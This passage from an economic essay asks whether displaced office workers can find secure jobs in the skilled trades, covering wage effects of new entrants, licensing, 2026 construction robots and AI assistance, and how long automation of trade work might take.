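Howard explains in a University of Utah article that "you need someone to come in and frame the house" before the plumbers and electricians can finish it. Workers in different trades complement each other, just as electricians and transformers do. Newcomers therefore compete with people in their own trade and create work for people in the others.

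This is the most encouraging evidence for mass retraining, but it depends on which trades people choose. More labourers and framers would mean more houses for electricians to wire, whereas more electricians would mostly compete with each other unless the number of framers also grew. Office workers are usually advised to become electricians or plumbers, and hardly ever roofers. The country has only about 840,000 electricians, so if one in five of a million newcomers joined them, their number would rise by 24 per cent, and at an elasticity of −1 their pay would fall by about as much.

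Early evidence from the second Trump administration is similar. In *Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0*, Cox and East (2026) compared areas where immigration arrests jumped during 2025 with areas where they didn't. Employment fell by 4 per cent among likely undocumented immigrants who remained in the country. US-born workers did not gain jobs, and Cox and East saw no sign that employers had raised pay to attract them. Fortune (2026) reports that employers had scaled back instead. Among US-born men with no more than a high-school education, employment fell by 1.3 per cent (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026).

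In a revised summary, Cox and East attribute the losses among US-born men partly to complementary work and partly to lower economic activity in the affected areas. The second cause resembles the feedback that critics of the advice worry about, in which some people stop earning and others lose work as a result. But the study covers less than a year, and raids can keep people away from shops and building sites in ways that office layoffs would not.

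We can't simply reverse the results of either American study to predict what happens when workers are added. A builder who suddenly loses a framing crew has to stop work, but one who is offered an extra crew still needs land, a loan and a buyer before starting another house.

### Whom licences protect

In Norway, the certificate requirement that kept immigrants out of electrical work also protected the pay of existing electricians. Finseraas compared licensed and unlicensed construction workers after 2004 and likewise found that only the unlicensed workers did worse.

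American licences and apprenticeships would keep many displaced office workers out of the licensed trades and push them into unlicensed construction jobs. Suppose that 2 million of the 8 million construction workers are in licensed trades, and that limits on training places let in only 100,000 of a million newcomers. The licensed trades would grow by 5 per cent. The other 900,000 newcomers would have to take unlicensed jobs, increasing that workforce of 6 million by 15 per cent.

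| | Workers now | Newcomers | Change in pay at an elasticity of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed trades | 2 million | 100,000 | −5% |
| Unlicensed jobs | 6 million | 900,000 | −15% |
| No licensing | 8 million | 1 million | −12.5% |

In this example, licensing protects a quarter of the workforce at the expense of the rest, whose unlicensed jobs generally pay less already. A 15 per cent cut would reduce the median pay of labourers and helpers from $46,680 to about $39,700, which is less than most of the displaced clerks used to earn. The electrician's wage in the recruitment advertisement may therefore hold up well, because most people who respond to the advertisement never become electricians.

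Licensing rules don't keep out people who are already licensed. In Norway, about as many certified electricians worked outside construction as in it, and those outside could move into construction during a boom. If high pay draws former electricians in the United States back to the trade, they will be working years before anyone who starts an apprenticeship now qualifies.

Abolishing licences would spread the pay cut more evenly, but it would also let untrained people wire houses. Norway has instead protected its lowest-paid builders by setting minimum pay rates for the whole industry. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that these rates raised pay for the lowest-paid, while immigration seems to have reduced it for higher-paid workers. Minimum rates work best when demand is strong, as it was in Norway for most of those years. In a slump, contractors who can't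 pay former office workers less than the minimum may not hire them.

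## Could machines take over trade work before retraining pays off?

Machines probably won't take over most trade work before an apprenticeship started in 2027 pays off. The robots on building sites in late 2026 mostly repeat one task in new construction, such as marking floors or drilling holes, and repairs in older buildings are much harder for them. What happens in the 2040s is far less certain, and pay could fall well before machines can do a whole job.

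The date matters because a career changer needs years of trade earnings to recover the cost of training. The 42-year-old office supervisor in the earlier example would be finishing her training in 2030. She would break even in 2032 against a $48,000 office job, but not until the 2050s against her old salary. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still have jobs in 2030 that are not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

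### What robots do on building sites

Contractors use robots mainly to measure and mark. In *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), a survey by the construction research firm BuiltWorlds, 45 per cent of respondents used them for layout, or marking on the floor where walls and pipes will go. Another 35 per cent used them to scan finished work, and no other use exceeded 6 per cent. Only 16 per cent used robots regularly across their projects, and none called them a standard part of operations.

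BuiltWorlds (2026) also reports that the share of contractors using robots "to some degree" rose from 29 to 79 per cent in a year, but this figure deserves caution. Contractors who had tried a robot (32 per cent), used robots selectively (19 per cent) or used them regularly (16 per cent) add up to only 67 per cent, so the 79 per cent probably includes some who were still looking into using robots. Construction Briefing reports that BuiltWorlds' 2025 survey, which also counted automated machinery, found use falling from 65 to 46 per cent, and real use is unlikely to swing so widely.

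Layout robots are established products. Dusty Robotics sells one that prints building plans onto concrete floors. Building Design+Construction's *50 companies delivering robotics in construction* (2026) lists its output as 10,000 to 15,000 square feet a day. It has marked more than 91 million square feet so far. The robot replaces chalk lines and tape measures, but people still build everything it marks.

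Drilling robots are newer. In July 2026 the toolmaker DEWALT began selling one that drills holes in data-centre floors, where crews anchor the server racks. DEWALT's *Revolutionizing Construction* (2026) says that in a year-long trial the robots drilled more than 230,000 holes and saved 190 weeks over 26 phases of construction, or about seven weeks per phase. In Construction Executive's *DEWALT Unveils New Drilling Robot Designed for Data Centers* (2026), an executive says the cost per hole fell from $65 to about $20. These are the seller's figures. If they are right, the robots saved about $400,000 per phase, which is small for a data centre, so the seven weeks probably matter more to the customer. According to The Robot Report, the trial involved only two sizes of hole, and the robot needs an open area of concrete.

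Robots that finish drywall, the plasterboard inside most American buildings, are at an earlier stage than their publicity suggests. People still do most drywall work by hand, according to ENR's *JLG Acquire Canvas, Maker of Drywall-finishing Robotics Platform*. A Stanford lecturer quoted in Sukel (2025) counts Canvas, which makes these robots, among the "really successful" robotics companies. The lift manufacturer JLG bought Canvas in January 2026 and in July was showing a preview model that a worker controls, according to ILH's *JLG previews the Canvas Robotics drywall robot* (2026). A competitor, Okibo, sells a fully autonomous machine that can finish 1,000 square feet an hour and has covered more than a million square feet in Europe. At that speed, one machine working full time would finish a million square feet in about six months.

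Earthmoving has gone further towards removing the worker. *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) describes excavators working in Texas and Nevada with nobody in the cab. They clear ground and make rough cuts, and alert a person elsewhere if they get stuck. Bedrock says people usually need five years or more to master an excavator, so long training does not by itself protect a job. Investors expect more automation. Bedrock has raised $350 million, and *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that SoftBank backed a $200 million investment in Bedrock’s competitor Gravis.

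Solar farms suit robots because workers lift thousands of identical panels, each weighing 75 to 100 pounds. In March 2026, Maximo's robots finished installing 100 MW of panels in California. PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026) gives the company's figure of up to 24 panels an hour per worker, nearly double what crews in the area install by hand. That 100 MW was about 0.2 per cent of the large-scale solar capacity the US government expected the country to add in 2026. Maximo said most other solar robots were still in small tests.

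By November, other companies were moving beyond tests. *Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project* (2026) describes one automated system working on part of a large site. *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects* (Thibault, 2026) reports that MasTec, a contractor, planned to use robots across its solar projects. If output per worker doubles, companies would have to build twice as much solar to employ the same number of installers.

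McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* explains that most automation in construction happens away from the site, in factories that make walls, floors and beams. Unlike a factory, a building site changes constantly and is full of moving people and machines. BuiltWorlds lists Randek, whose robotic lines make timber wall panels and roof trusses, and Toggle, which assembles cages of reinforcing steel. Prefabrication can reduce site work without any robots on site, as it did for Rosendin's crews in Abilene.

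General-purpose robots for construction are still in the laboratory. The human-shaped robot in *Beyond Human-Derived Motion* (2026) stacked blocks of a fixed size at fixed positions, a task the researchers chose because it needs no trade judgement. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), a two-armed robot lined up a drill and made a hole in a wall, but a person had to choose the spot, bring the arm close and withdraw it. The robot drilled more accurately on its own than when a person steered it remotely, so precision was not the obstacle in that experiment.

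### Why old buildings are harder

A robot pays off when it can repeat a task many times after one set-up. DEWALT's robot takes about 80 seconds to drill a small hole. If a worker takes ten times as long, as the company's best figure implies, the robot saves 12 minutes per hole. Suppose that delivering it and setting it up takes four hours:

holes needed to save time = 240 minutes ÷ 12 minutes = 20

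A data centre needs thousands of holes. A plumber hanging a boiler in a kitchen might need four before driving to the next house.

Drilling is also the easy part of that job. Few old houses have accurate plans, and previous owners may have rerouted pipes or added sockets without recording the changes. A plumber may have to find a leak from a stain two rooms away, open as little of the wall as possible, and loosen a corroded joint by feel. Electrical cable bends unpredictably when pulled through a wall, which makes it awkward for a robot to handle. The plumber may also have to work while the family is at home with the water off.

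Mistakes in this work can be dangerous. A badly wired socket, for example, can start a fire months later. Canvas's chief executive says in Bluebeam's *No Plans?* that the company started with drywall partly because building codes do not govern the finish and errors are "infinitely fixable".

These obstacles will shrink as AI improves and manufacturers design equipment that machines can connect and replace. A landlord may also find it cheaper to replace a whole heating unit than to pay someone to diagnose it. But old buildings stay in use for decades, so repair will probably need people for longer than new construction. This gives displaced workers who are worried about robots a reason to prefer repair work, even though building data centres pays more.

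### AI as an assistant

AI can help tradespeople without doing any physical work. A heating technician can photograph a control board, ask an AI model for likely faults, and test them in order. Software can check an electrical drawing against the code and flag an undersized cable before anyone installs it. An apprentice can ask a model why a circuit needs a particular breaker without interrupting the electrician. Somebody still has to notice physical problems, such as a damp control board or a drawing that doesn't match the building.

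Contractors already see some benefit from AI, much of it probably in office work. In a survey of 1,000 companies, about 38 per cent of contractors said AI had measurably affected their business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reports that the engineering firm Bechtel uses an AI agent to divide projects into work packages in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks.

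In the summer 2026 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 51 per cent of firms expected AI and robotics to have a positive effect on the industry over the next five years, 21 per cent a mixed effect and 8 per cent a negative one. Within their own firms, they expected the largest changes in desk work such as estimating, documents and scheduling. This is mildly reassuring for electricians, because contractors know their crews' work. But an employer would count needing fewer workers for the same job as a positive effect. The forecast also covers only the years to 2031, about when someone who starts training in 2027 would qualify.

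### Which tasks the machines take

Whether a tool raises or lowers a worker's pay may depend on which part of the job it takes over. Autor and Thompson compare two occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018.

| Occupation | What computers took over | Change in pay | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing and basic arithmetic | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Tracking stock and calculating prices | −13% | +175% |

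Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks to automation. The problem-solving that remained required more expertise, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more. Inventory clerks instead lost their expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Many more people could then do the job, which pushed pay down.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations, measuring expertise by how specialised the words describing each task are. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by 18 per cent. The data predate modern AI, and expertise isn't the only thing that affects pay. If machines do most of the tasks in a job, employers may need so few people that expertise no longer protects workers' wages.

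New tools could raise or lower the skill an electrician needs. If software writes the quotes and robots drill the holes, electricians will spend more of their time on faults and complicated wiring, and the best of them should earn more. If a headset can show a beginner which wire goes where, many more people could do the work, for lower pay. Autor and Thompson name the skilled trades among the fields that AI tools could open to more workers.

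Licensing makes the second outcome less likely for electricians in the near future. A beginner in Texas would still need 8,000 hours of supervised work, even with a perfect headset. Unlicensed trades have no such barrier. Canvas's chief executive says a crew can learn to produce good drywall in four months with his robot, compared with four years by hand. That is a sales claim, and people trained this way may depend on the machine. If it is true, though, displaced workers could enter the trade much sooner, and the shorter training would tend to lower its pay.

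Even the better outcome for electricians could be bad for newcomers, because apprentices do many of the simple tasks. A contractor can afford to teach a first-year apprentice partly because the apprentice also drills holes and carries materials. If a machine does that work more cheaply, the contractor has less reason to take on an apprentice. Autor and Thompson see the same problem for junior programmers and mention trade apprenticeships as one way for beginners to gain experience, but this works less well if machines also take over beginners' work in the trades.

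### If AI learns to run the robots

Progress could be much faster than you would expect from today's robots. An AI that could do any job that people can do on a computer could probably also learn to operate machines, as people already do by remote control. Much manual work used to be hard to automate because nobody could write down rules for it, but Autor and Thompson point out that modern AI can learn such skills from examples. Once AI made office work cheap, the main limit on growth would be the supply of power stations, factories and data centres. Companies would then gain most by automating the work of the welders, electricians and equipment operators who build them.

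The most serious challenge to the idea that displaced workers can find safety in the trades is that machines could take over trade work before retraining pays off. Trade jobs are fairly safe if AI advances slowly, but few office workers would then need them. AI that advances fast enough to displace millions of office workers could automate trade work next.

But people would first have to build and wire the factories that make the robots. Suppose a robot could do everything an electrician does and, by working two shifts, replace two people. Replacing the country's 840,000 electricians would then take 420,000 robots. A manufacturer making 100,000 a year would need more than four years to build them, even if every robot went to electrical work. States would also have to let machines do work that now requires a licence, and insurers would want evidence that the machines were safe. Even for rough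 digging, Bedrock tested its excavators under human supervision for a year before it took the operators out of the cab. Demand for human electricians could well rise in the meantime.

These delays would not save the jobs permanently. Robots will need maintenance, but if one technician could look after 20 of them, 420,000 robots would need 21,000 technicians, a fortieth of the number of workers they replaced. Robots could also help to build more robots.

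Even if robots that could do an electrician's whole job appeared in 2030, they could hardly replace most electricians before 2035. The supervisor who started training in 2027 would have recovered the cost by then, compared with taking the $48,000 office job. Someone who loses an office job in 2031 and qualifies as an electrician in 2035 could not count on having time to recover it.
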